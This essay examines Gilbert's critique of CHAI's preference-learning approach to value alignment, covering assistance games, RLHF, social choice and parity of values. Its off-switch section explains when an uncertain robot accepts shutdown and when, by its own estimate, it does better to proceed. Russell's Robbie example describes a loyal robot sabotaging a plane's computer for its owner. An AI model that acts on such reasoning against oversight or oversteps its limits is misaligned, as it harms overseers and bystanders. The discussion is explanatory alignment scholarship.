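# Thomas Krendl Gilbert's critique of preference-based value alignment

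## Gilbert's place at CHAI and how machines learn preferences

Value alignment is the project of making an AI system pursue what the relevant people value. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, tries to do this by building machines that learn human preferences rather than carry out a goal a programmer fixed in advance. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who did his doctoral work at CHAI, argues that a machine could learn preferences very well and still leave political questions unanswered: which people count, where their values come from, and what they can do if they object to the result.

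In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) trace this disagreement among colleagues to an assumption they find in value alignment, that an exact description of what people value already exists or is there for a machine to discover. The three contributed equally to the article and state in it that CHAI and a Newcombe Fellowship funded Gilbert. CHAI announced the article on its website in *Tom Gilbert Article to Appear in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

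Gilbert came to AI from the history of ideas. Emerj's *Tom Gilbert*, an author's note from his doctoral years, lists a Cambridge M.Phil. in political thought and intellectual history. At Berkeley he designed his own PhD, in Machine Ethics and Epistemology, and filed his dissertation in the summer of 2021 under the name Thomas J Gilbert. In *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, Gilbert (2021) thanks Stuart Russell, the computer scientist whose ideas shape CHAI's programme, and Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director, for a welcome there "without which neither my dissertation nor PhD would exist". Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist, sat on the dissertation committee. She also co-authored the assistance game, the formal model of value alignment that the dissertation's introduction examines at length. Gilbert calls the model "profound" and presents his dissertation as completing it.

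After graduating, Gilbert became a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell Tech's Digital Life Initiative (CHAI, 2021). He later advised an initiative on AI and society (The New York Academy of Sciences, *Staff Spotlight*). He is now founder and chief executive of Hortus AI, which he made public in February 2025. According to New America's *Thomas Krendl Gilbert*, the company's mission is to help local communities adopt AI on their own terms.

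The political side of Gilbert's argument appeared early, in "The Passions and the Reward Functions: Rival Views of AI Safety?", a paper he submitted in August 2019 to a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, which a learning system tries to maximise. According to CHAI's *Thomas Gilbert Submits "The Passions and the Reward Functions"* (2019), the paper compares approaches to AI safety with schools of classical political economy and sorts them into four camps. The approaches include CHAI's own programme; the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profit groups; and value-sensitive design, a method for bringing ethical concerns into engineering from the start. The paper also explores what the camps could learn from one another, drawing on old disputes about how free markets relate to human preferences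 and to political sovereignty.

An economist who takes consumers' preferences as given, and asks only how to satisfy them, sets aside the question of where those preferences came from and who may overrule them. An engineer can do the same without noticing. *Thomas Krendl Gilbert*, a Federation of American Scientists biography from his doctoral years, describes his interest in popular sovereignty as a way of resolving ambiguous norms, which is a political theorist's answer to that question.

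### From fixed objectives to learned ones

Russell himself criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine pursues it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that this model fails outside the laboratory because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt, and so does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Russell's real-world example is social media, where an algorithm that maximises clicks can learn to make its users more predictable.

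Russell proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. In an earlier version for Scientific American, Russell stated the first principle in terms of human "values" and added that the machine has no purpose of its own. In his later essay, he uses "values" and "preferences" interchangeably, and much of Gilbert's argument depends on whether that is justified.

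Preference learning means estimating a reward function from what people choose, do or say they prefer. Inverse reinforcement learning does this from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the machine learns how to act. The inverse method starts with the actions and infers the reward function that best explains them. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour (someone who walks into the kitchen may want coffee, lunch or a moment alone), so the algorithm needs a rule for choosing among them. It also needs an assumption about how well people pursue what they want. The simplest is that they do so perfectly. A common alternative is that they choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better actions are more likely but bad ones remain possible.

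Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning on its own. First, a robot that watches a person's morning routine and adopts the reward function it infers will try to get coffee for itself rather than for the person. Second, the method assumes that the person does the task efficiently while the robot watches, which is a poor way to teach. A good teacher explains the steps, shows where the spare coffee is, and lets the pupil make a few bad cups.

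### The assistance game

Their answer was to make the robot and the human players in one game. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and Russell now calls it an assistance game. Formally it is a tuple,

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩,

with these parts:

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T gives the transitions: the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions.
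- Θ is the set of possible values of a reward parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants. Only the human observes θ.
- R is the reward function. It assigns a number to each combination of state, actions and θ, and both players receive that same number.
- P₀ is the probability distribution from which the starting state and θ come. Both players know it.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

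At each step both players see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and collect the shared reward. The world then moves to a new state. The rules don't require the robot to learn or the human to teach, but both have reason to, because they share a reward that only the human can see.

A small case shows the learning. Suppose θ has two possible values, "wants coffee" and "wants tea", and the robot begins with even odds. The human walks to the coffee machine. The robot's model of human behaviour gives that action a probability of 0.9 if the human wants coffee and 0.2 if the human wants tea (perhaps the cups are kept there). By Bayes' rule the robot's belief in coffee becomes

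(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

If the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, a robot that is 0.82 sure the human wants coffee gets an expected value of 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 by fetching it straight away. Asking first secures 1, minus the nuisance of the question, so the robot should ask whenever that nuisance is less than 0.36. If the human makes a second trip to the machine, and the robot treats it as fresh evidence of the same strength, its belief rises to about 0.95 and it should ask only if the nuisance is less than about 0.09.

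The human in this game can do better by first making items they value slightly less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and the robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that assumes the human is choosing this way would then conclude that θ is below one half, act on the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to this human. If the human had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. The human would give up 0.02 at the start and gain 4.1 later. In the best solution, the human makes one of each for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55.

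People who know that a machine is learning from them therefore have a reason to act differently than they would alone, and a machine that doesn't account for this will misinterpret what they do. The paper tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. On every measure, demonstrations designed to teach did better than demonstrations designed to collect reward. The robot also did best when it assumed that the human was moderately rational. If it assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it assumed perfect rationality, many different preferences predicted the same path. The demonstrator was an algorithm, so the results show what an ideal teacher would do but not how closely real people match it.

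### Why uncertainty should make the robot defer

Russell is drawn to this approach because it offers a way to keep machines under human control. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot reach the objective once it is off. A machine that is unsure of the objective does not have the same reason to resist.

Suppose the robot is considering an act but does not know its worth to the human, U. It can act at once, which is worth E[U], the average of U over its beliefs. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can announce the plan and wait. A human who knows U will let the plan proceed if U is positive and press the switch if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This is never less than E[U] or zero. The robot therefore accepts the off switch, because the human's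 choice whether to press it gives information about U. For example, if the robot thinks the act has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6.

Russell's general result is that a robot uncertain about human preferences has a "non-negative incentive" to let people switch it off. The incentive can be zero, because the robot has reason to defer only while it has something left to learn from the human. A robot already certain that the act is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting. If no further evidence could arrive, the robot might as well average its beliefs into one reward function and maximise that, which is the standard model again.

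The value of waiting also depends on how well the human judges. In the example above, if the human makes the wrong call with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e. Once e passes 0.4, the robot does better to go ahead, by its own estimate. Researchers have extended the model to imperfectly rational humans, but the robot then needs an accurate account of their imperfections.

The robot's starting beliefs matter too. Russell says that a robot solving an assistance game will not leave people worse off, provided these beliefs meet certain conditions. Some condition is necessary because, under Bayes' rule, a possibility that starts at probability zero stays there whatever the evidence. If the human in the kitchen wants water but the designer listed only coffee and tea, the robot will grow more and more confident of something false and may stop asking. People have to draw up the list and decide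 who "the human" is, since the basic game has only one. Russell counts handling many people, and people whose preferences change, among the open problems.

### Preference learning in language models

Chatbots are trained with a method related to assistance games, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, usually assuming that the chance of preferring one answer depends on the gap between the two answers' scores (a gap of 1 gives about a 73 per cent chance). They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places this within a wider family of preference fine-tuning methods. Some of them, descended from direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward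 model and adjust the language model on the comparisons directly. Developers now also train on rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests. TWIML AI Podcast's *AI Trends 2026* (2026) describes such rewards as central to progress in mathematics and coding. They help little in judging whether an answer is tactful or fair, so developers still rely on people's preferences for that.

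Standard RLHF involves less interaction between people and the machine than the assistance game does. The raters' part ends once they have chosen between answers. They may never use the product, and most of the people who use it never rated anything. The finished model also doesn't keep an updated estimate of its user's reward function, which is what made the kitchen robot stop to ask. In *A Sustainable Path for AI Development to Empower Communities*, Gilbert (2025) objects that the method treats the public as a "passive data source" from which companies extract preferences, while keeping decisions about what the system is for to themselves.

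## Whose preferences count in an assistance game

In standard RLHF, a company picks the raters. An assistance game seems to involve no such choice, because the robot serves the only human in the game. In his dissertation, Gilbert starts from what a person has to do to be that human.

### The human as teacher

Gilbert takes the main idea of the assistance game to be the role it invents for the human. Someone who wants coffee must turn making it into a task, demonstrate the task, see what the robot does and demonstrate again. Gilbert compares this to a Platonic dialogue, with the robot as Socrates and the human as the person struggling to define what they are doing. The designer reads the dialogue and can change its rules. If the human teaches badly, the designer can divide the task into smaller pieces or let the robot learn directly from the room.

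Gilbert finds two assumptions in this arrangement. The first, learnability, is that people's demonstrations carry information about what they value. The second, partial observability, is that an observer can tell from people's visible behavior which actions matter to their purpose and which are noise. Neither holds automatically, since a kitchen needs sensors and the cook needs patience and some idea of how the robot learns. Gilbert therefore spends little time on whether people could play the game and asks instead "how we would have to reorganize ourselves" to play it.

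This reading departs from the formal model where Gilbert writes that the human need not have an expert grasp of their own reasons, and that if they did, the robot could simply watch. In the formal game, the human knows θ exactly and still has reason to teach, so the point about roles still holds once this is corrected.

Gilbert says this is "not a critique of what technical communities are in fact doing". The word "profound" refers to the model's treatment of deliberation as a problem of coordination between a human teacher and a robot pupil. The ideal teacher need not exist. Gilbert borrows from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce the idea that researchers can suppose such a person is possible and so work out what it would take for one to exist.

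### A private lesson on a public road

Suppose a driver teaches a personal self-driving car how to cruise on a highway, pass through a four-way stop, merge into traffic and go round cyclists. Gilbert grants that the lessons succeed and that nobody gets hurt. The car learns exactly how much its owner values each manoeuvre.

The car in the example has learned precisely what one person wants, but the road also belongs to people who took no part in the lessons. People who never drive down that street still pay to repair its potholes through their taxes, and pedestrians and cyclists use it too. Its layout reflects earlier decisions about how much room each group gets. Gilbert notes that a century ago the car gave cities a reason to narrow their sidewalks, and this became a major political dispute.

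Gilbert also expects the lessons to change the road itself. Cars would need a vast new communications network to observe what drivers were demonstrating, and designers would have to break driving into separate tasks. This half of the case is weaker because the dissertation describes cars with several laser sensors covering all directions, which might observe enough without a new network, although the road would still be public.

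An example with invented numbers, not Gilbert's, shows the difficulty. Driving fast down a street is worth +3 to the driver and −2 to each pedestrian, while driving slowly is worth 0 to everyone. The car adds up the rewards of the people in the game and chooses the speed with the larger total.

| People in the game | Total for driving fast | The car's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | +3 | Fast |
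| Driver and one pedestrian | 3 − 2 = +1 | Fast |
| Driver and two pedestrians | 3 − 4 = −1 | Slow |

Even if the car learned each of these values without error, the best speed would still depend on who was in the game, and the car can't settle that from anything it observes inside the game. If only the driver is in the game, the pedestrians' losses count only as much as the driver cares about them. The off switch doesn't help either, because the person who controls it gains 3 by leaving it alone.

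Gilbert considers two repairs. Planners at a company such as Waymo could give demonstrations for a whole fleet, so that what the cars learned applied to a city rather than to one owner. Firms that sell cars to individuals could seek "CIRL certifications", which would keep what a car learns from its owner within limits that city or federal bodies could oversee. Gilbert thinks both would still treat the road as a scarce resource to use efficiently and would put off the question of what the road is for. Houston might want fewer cars downtown to make the area more livable, while the Chicago region might want a service that links wealthy suburbs with the South Side. Gilbert thinks that citizens have to make such choices and that the cars' designers are in no position to do so.

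Certification deserves more credit than this suggests, and Gilbert later calls for new certification standards. A city council could include the two pedestrians in the standard, and the car would then slow down. But the certificate would only record the council's earlier decision to include them.

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021), which Gilbert co-wrote, helps to explain why engineers might miss this. The paper notes in passing that certain AI safety formalisms, such as CIRL, can serve both as mechanism design and as an interface between a user and a robot. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that devises rules for people whose interests conflict. A mechanism has to suit everyone under its rules, not only the person using the robot. In a game with one human, the user and the people under the rules look like the same group, so an engineer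 who has built a good interface may believe the mechanism design problem is solved too.

The same paper describes several traps for technical researchers, taken from earlier work on fairness in machine learning. In the formalism trap, the mathematics leaves out an important part of the human context. For example, people often judge fairness by the procedure, so a pedestrian might accept a speed that a council set after a public hearing but resent the same speed if a carmaker chose it. In the ripple effect trap, designers overlook how a technology changes the society around it. Andrus and colleagues say that most technical researchers working on self-driving cars treat the cars' effects on traffic and roads as more features to model and do not ask whether such cars should dominate transport. Adding every pedestrian to the game would correct the sum in the table, but the sum would still not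 reflect whether there was a hearing, or include people who have already given up walking there.

### Russell's answer: count everyone

Russell (2019) had dealt with part of this in *Human Compatible*, two years before the dissertation. He imagines Robbie, a robot loyal only to its owner, Harriet. Harriet has forgotten her anniversary dinner and has a meeting with the secretary-general at the same time, so Robbie arranges a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. Making Harriet liable for what Robbie does would only teach Robbie to avoid detection. Even a law-abiding Robbie would cut in at the checkout and walk past a man having a heart attack to keep Harriet's ice cream from melting. Russell concludes that a loyal machine must also consider other people's preferences. In a review, *Russell’s Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson disputes the claim that society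 cannot allow machines that work only to please their owners.

Russell proposes giving everyone's preferences equal weight and maximising the total. He draws on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose a machine acting for a population is indifferent between two outcomes whenever everyone in the population is. Given this and the usual axioms of rational choice, the machine must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem does not fix the weights, but Harsanyi argued separately that an impersonal agent should make them equal.

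The theorem also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the world. CHAI (2020) lists a generalisation that drops this condition among its early results on many humans. As Russell explains it, each person's weight then changes over time according to how well their starting beliefs match what happens. If the driver thinks accidents on the street are rare and a pedestrian thinks they are common, the machine will gradually give more weight to whichever of them turns out to be right. In this version, observation does affect how much a person counts, but only for people already in the population.

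So Russell does say whose preferences count. He includes both pedestrians, and the car slows down. He reaches this answer by moral argument, which is consistent with Gilbert's claim that watching people cannot supply it. Someone must also make further decisions before a machine can use the answer. Harsanyi would ignore the preferences of people who actively want others to suffer, so somebody has to identify and exclude those preferences. Utilities also have to be on the same scale before anyone can add them. Russell's example is Alice, who will give up a lollipop to avoid a pinprick. She behaves the same way whether the two are worth +1 and −1 to her or +1000 and −1000. Similarly, the −2 in the table could be −20 on the driver's scale, and the pedestrian's choices might look the same.

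### Games with several people in them

Russell and colleagues also extended the assistance game while Gilbert was at CHAI. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) begin *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* by granting that a game with one human and one machine is a poor model of recommendation systems, self-driving cars and parole algorithms. Their version has N humans, each with a private reward function, and the robot maximises some combination of the N rewards, such as the sum or the reward of whoever does worst. The designer has to choose how to combine the rewards as well as whose rewards to include. On the road with one pedestrian, driving fast gives the higher total reward (+1 against 0), but driving slowly is better for whoever does worst (0 against −2).

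Once people's interests differ, they have a reason to mislead the robot. A lone pedestrian who loses 2 when the car drives fast could act as though the loss were 4. The car would then calculate a total of −1 and slow down. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which implies that a deterministic procedure can rule out strategic behaviour only by letting one person choose the outcome or by limiting the possible outcomes to two.

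In a second paper from the same year, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) propose a way around the theorem. They have people demonstrate their preferences while doing work that matters to them, so that a misleading demonstration has a downside for them. In a vote among three people on three options, they calculate that if the demonstration has no consequences of its own, a person's best vote depends on what the others do in a third of possible preferences. The share falls to a ninth when people care about those consequences as much as about the robot's later action. They also discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was making racist remarks within a day. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences.

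Both papers take the N people as given. The remedy also favours people who have more opportunity to demonstrate their preferences. The driver spends hours at the wheel, while the pedestrian crosses the street in a few seconds and may not know that a car is learning from anyone. Somebody would have to arrange for pedestrians to take part.

CHAI has acknowledged this limit. In its 2020 progress report, it called the game with one human a model of the human race and its machines, "each construed monolithically", and said that having many people brings complications. CHAI (2022) repeated the point. Some of the most advanced later work still models only one human. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales the game with one human and one assistant to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible settings of the reward parameters, far more than earlier versions could handle. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*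 (2026) allows the single human's preferences to change from round to round.

### What social choice takes as given

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. In 2024, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, including Russell, argued that it should guide alignment. According to the summary in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they argue that disagreement will persist, so designers should choose a principled way to combine views instead of looking for one true preference.

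Developers already combine views, often without choosing how. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under ideal conditions, the usual method of fitting a reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, which comes from a voting rule. An answer's score is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The rule tends to favour compromise. Suppose six raters rank three answers A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with the other answers and B wins 70 per cent, so B comes first although most raters prefer A. If two of the four raters who put B first are removed, A's score rises to 75 per cent, B's falls to about 63, and A comes first.

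Halpern and colleagues define these scores over a "target population of annotators", which is an input to their mathematics. They discuss the difficulty of generalising from the raters a company samples to the broader population of users. Better sampling can reduce this statistical problem, but it cannot determine whether the population should include people who are affected by the product without ever using it.

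In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) come closer to protecting the pedestrian. They summarise everything a model does in use as a list of numbers, its "impact", and assume that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of those numbers. A designer can then find the model with the greatest total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group. They illustrate this with people's real preferences about kidney allocation, food distribution, chatbot answers and trolley problems. On the road, a rule that nobody may lose more than 1 would stop the car driving fast as soon as one pedestrian was in the game, even though driving fast would still give a total of +1. But the method starts from a list of people and a weight for each, and the limit doesn't protect anyone missing from that list.

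The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) treats alignment among conflicting parties as partly a problem of mechanism design, because the parties may misreport what they want. Andrus and colleagues warned that an interface could hide this half of the problem. The survey, too, takes the set of parties as given.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, come closest to Gilbert's position. They use "stakeholders" for everyone a system affects, including the public at large, and identify collective decisions at every stage of development, starting with whether to build the system at all. They think people should decide democratically how much weight each group gets, for instance through a council advised by experts. They acknowledge that their mathematics can help evaluate efforts to find and empower marginalised people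 but cannot replace those efforts. Five years after Gilbert's dissertation, these specialists in social choice thus saw limits to their own methods similar to those he saw in the assistance game.

### Does it matter yet?

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe are impatient with the question "aligned with whom?". They say nobody yet knows how to align a very powerful machine with anyone, so it is too early to argue over who benefits. In an essay on human and AI values, Joe Carlsmith describes how followers of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky accuse people who ask the question of fighting over a "poisoned banana". Carlsmith grants much of this, including that the question can divide people and encourage a race for control, and that the answer won't matter if everyone dies, but he still thinks it is worth asking. Yudkowsky argues that slightly wrong values lead somewhere terrible once a powerful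 system pursues them to the limit. Carlsmith points out that nobody has shown why this should apply to the differences between humans and machines but not to those between one human and another.

The objection is sound wherever everyone's interests agree. Suppose the car has a third option, driving off a bridge, which is worth −100 to the driver and to everyone below. The car would reject this option no matter whose preferences it counted, so engineers can work on preventing it without settling that question. A machine that might kill everyone is a problem of this kind. The choice between driving fast and slowly does depend on who counts, and the objection does not apply to Gilbert's example, because that car has already learned its owner's wishes perfectly. The question of whose preferences count already arises for cars and chatbots that work well enough to sell.

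Designers may also be unable to leave the question of whose preferences count until later. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) examines what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values people choose afterwards. He suspects that this may be wrong, because systems built to maximise a reward suit moral theories that maximise some good and may fit badly with individual rights. Research on robots that learn from several people gives a similar reason to doubt that people can be added afterwards. Methods designed for one human assume that the demonstrations are honest, and Fickinger and colleagues found that a single strategic demonstrator could easily skew the result once several people shared a robot. A designer who first perfects how the car learns from the driver and adds the pedestrians later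 may have to change how the car learns as well as whom it learns from.

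## Why plural and changing values resist a single reward function

Dobbe and colleagues argue that sometimes there is no ranking of the options yet for a preference learner to infer. Suppose a city has settled whose preferences count, and a machine asks drivers, pedestrians, bus riders and taxpayers whether the transport budget should go on a bus line or on subsidised robotaxis. A preference learner would treat their honest answers as evidence of how the two options rank, even if no such ranking exists yet.

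They distinguish normative uncertainty from normative indeterminacy. In normative uncertainty, a standard exists but the machine hasn't learned it yet. In normative indeterminacy, people have no prior standard or consensus that covers the system, so they have to make one. For example, a self-driving car that doesn't know which side of the road a country drives on faces uncertainty, which it can resolve by observing traffic. Before the country had a rule, observation couldn't have settled the question because people drove on both sides.

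The 2019 version of the article did not yet make this distinction and used "normative uncertainty", a term in its subtitle, for both situations. Dobbe and colleagues built that version around Rekognition, Amazon's image recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) trained it on public arrest photos, searched for members of Congress, and got false matches. People of colour made up 40 per cent of those wrongly matched. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommends for such a risky task.

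Engineers can measure how many false matches each threshold produces, but no measurement can determine whether to judge safety by what Amazon had agreed with its customers, as Amazon did, or by what the public should have to put up with, as the ACLU did. This is indeterminacy under the 2021 definitions. Calling it uncertainty would suggest that engineers could resolve it in their usual way, by putting probabilities on the unknown quantity and collecting more data.

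### Three views of a heap of sand

A heap of sand that loses one grain at a time eventually stops being a heap, but it is hard to say which grain made the difference. Dobbe and colleagues match three philosophical views of this puzzle with three attitudes to values in AI, each of which favours a different kind of feedback.

| View | How many grains make a heap? | Standard | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
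| Epistemicism | An exact number, even if nobody knows it | Metanormativism | Preference learning |
| Ontic incomparabilism | No number, even for someone who knew everything about the universe | Value pluralism | Refusal |
| Semantic indeterminism | Whatever number a community of speakers agrees on | Fuzziness | Equitable outcomes |

Metanormativists look for rules about how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. They assume that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equal. Value pluralists deny that any scheme could rank all human values. They endorse outright rejection of a system as feedback, as when critics compare facial recognition to plutonium. Fuzziness is the belief that the lines between different communities' ways of talking are blurred. The article's example is research on algorithmic fairness, which has produced many definitions of bias and many tools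 for reducing it.

Russell's programme falls under the first view because it treats human preferences as already there for the machine to learn. The assistance game assigns every outcome a number, so any two outcomes can be compared. But calling the programme epistemicist overstates what it assumes. Epistemicism is a theory about vague words like "heap", and philosophers find it hard to believe. Russell could reject it and still use the assistance game, which requires only that the human's preferences be complete, so the argument against him has to be about completeness.

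The categories are imprecise in other ways too. Mark Zuckerberg once wondered aloud whether a mathematical law governs whom and what people care about. The 2021 version moves this remark from semantic indeterminism, where the 2019 version had placed it, to epistemicism, where it fits better.

Dobbe and colleagues find preference learning, refusal and fairness measures all incomplete. Preference learning struggles where behaviour is hard to observe, either because people give few signals or because watching them would amount to surveillance or manipulation. An epistemicist could accept this, since there may still be a fact to find even when the evidence is limited. Their deeper objection is that such systems try to settle both what people value and how people should decide it in a single step at the start. Refusal can stop a bad system, but it is unclear whether it can lead to a fairer society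 without other feedback. Fairness measures leave the problem unresolved because someone still has to choose among the definitions of fairness.

### The bus and the robotaxi

The claim that some options have no ranking needs an argument of its own. The philosopher Ruth Chang has one, which Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out in steps. Applied to the city's choice, it runs:

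1. The robotaxi service is neither better nor worse for the city than the bus line.
2. The same service at ten cents less a ride is better than it was at the old price.
3. The cheaper service is still not better than the bus line.
4. If the original service and the bus line had been equal, the cheaper service would have beaten the bus line. So they were not equal.

Chang says such options are on a par, meaning people can compare them even though neither is better and they are not equal. A reward function cannot represent this, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If r(bus) = r(robotaxi) and r(cheaper robotaxi) > r(robotaxi), then r(cheaper robotaxi) > r(bus), which contradicts the third step.

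An epistemicist will reply that the city just doesn't know the ranking. Perhaps the robotaxi is worse than the bus by 0.3 on the true scale, and a ten-cent discount is worth 0.1. Then the first step is false because the bus is better, and the discount closes only part of the gap. A council that can't detect a gap of 0.3 will hesitate just as Chang describes.

Chang answers with the case of someone who tastes a slice of apple pie and a lemon sorbet and cares only about which is tastier to them. They may find neither tastier, and find that whipped cream improves the pie without making it tastier than the sorbet. Ignorance is an implausible explanation for this, because nobody knows better than they do how the two taste to them.

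This has some force for dessert, though people can be unsure even of their own tastes. It has much less for a bus line, because no council member has that kind of authority over what is good for a city, and everyone involved lacks a lot of information, including how many people will ride. Someone who thinks vagueness lies in language could add a third explanation, that "better for the city" is too vague a phrase to settle the matter. The small-improvement argument shows that one scale need not fit every choice, but it can't show that a particular public dispute is a case of parity rather than poor information.

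A second gap between Chang's argument and its use in AI is that Chang writes about one person weighing options, while Dobbe and colleagues explicitly extend the idea to groups with different interests and unequal power. But a group can be deadlocked even when each member has a complete ranking of the options. Such a deadlock still calls for a political decision, for reasons unrelated to parity.

Goodman concludes that if Chang is right, humans "do not have anything like a reward function" and AI cannot resolve hard choices. On this view, a person facing options on a par has to commit to one, and the commitment creates a new reason. In the assistance game, a person who has not yet committed would have no θ to report, so the robot's question would prompt them to make up their mind. In support, Goodman cites the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who found that people's preferences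 can reverse depending on whether an experimenter asks them to choose between options or to price them.

Goodman's main example, algorithmic fairness, is less convincing. Computer scientists have defined it in more than twenty ways, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three natural conditions for it generally cannot all hold at once. Goodman infers that the definitions are on a par, but two definitions can be incompatible even if one is better.

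### More than one number

The limit Goodman describes applies to single-number rewards, but a machine can use other kinds. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) share much of the complaint. They say that utility functions ignore the incomplete preferences that empirical work has found in real people, and suggest alternatives such as rewards with several components.

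For example, suppose each option is scored out of ten for affordability and for convenience, and one option is better than another only if it scores higher on one measure and no lower on the other. The bus gets (8, 4), the robotaxi (4, 8) and the cheaper robotaxi (4.2, 8). The cheaper robotaxi is better than the other robotaxi, and neither is better than the bus, as Chang's argument requires. But the rule is crude. A robotaxi scoring (7.9, 10) would still not be better than the bus, despite being far more convenient and only slightly less affordable. Someone has to decide when a large gain in convenience makes up for a small loss in affordability.

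Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make that a separate stage. In their model of human decisions, people evaluate options by several standards, weigh those standards against each other as far as they can, and then act on a ranking that may have gaps. A machine built on this model could flag a gap for the council, but the council would still have to fill it.

They also defend single-number rewards within limits. Where people readily trade one value against another, as in travel planning or buying groceries, they say a reward function can describe those values well. This weakens the bus and robotaxi example, because a commuter deciding how to get to work weighs time against comfort and probably does have something like a reward function. The case for a gap is stronger for the council, which is choosing what kind of transport the city will have.

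### What a reward model does with an even split

Developers usually fit a reward model with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If half the answers favour the bus and half the robotaxi, the model assigns both the same reward, whichever of three very different towns the answers came from. In the first, the residents are indifferent and answer at random. In the second, every resident is torn between two options that are on a par. In the third, half the residents want the bus, half want robotaxis, and the two sides are furious with each other.

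Asking about the cheaper robotaxi as well separates the first town from the others. Suppose everyone picks the better option when they see one, the torn residents still split evenly over the bus, and the discount is too small to convert anyone in the divided town. With equal numbers of answers for each pair, the results are:

| Comparison | Indifferent town | Torn or divided town | Best-fitting model of the torn or divided town |
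|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi over bus | 50% | 50% | 32% |
| Cheaper robotaxi over bus | 100% | 50% | 68% |
| Cheaper over dearer robotaxi | 100% | 100% | 82% |

The model can't fit the middle column. The two even splits require all three rewards to be equal, while the last row requires the cheaper robotaxi's reward to be far above the more expensive one's. The best compromise puts the bus in the middle, with the cheaper robotaxi about 0.76 above it and the more expensive one about 0.76 below. The model predicts that two-thirds of the town would choose the cheaper robotaxi over the bus. An official who trusted this prediction might cut fares by ten cents and cancel the bus line, expecting broad support.

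A town where each resident is torn between two options can look the same in preference data as a town divided between residents with firm, opposing views. Asking the same residents again would help tell the towns apart, since people with firm views will repeat their answers and torn people may not. A standard reward model can't use this difference because it doesn't keep track of who gave which answer.

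### The assumptions behind human feedback

In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), Lambert, Gilbert and Zick trace the method's history from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, with its advice to weigh goods by their probability, through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures to modern control theory. Researchers developed reinforcement learning on problems with a clear idea of success, such as using the least energy. Developers then applied it to language, where there is often no such idea. They also kept the word "value", which means expected future reward in the equations but something like a moral principle in ordinary speech.

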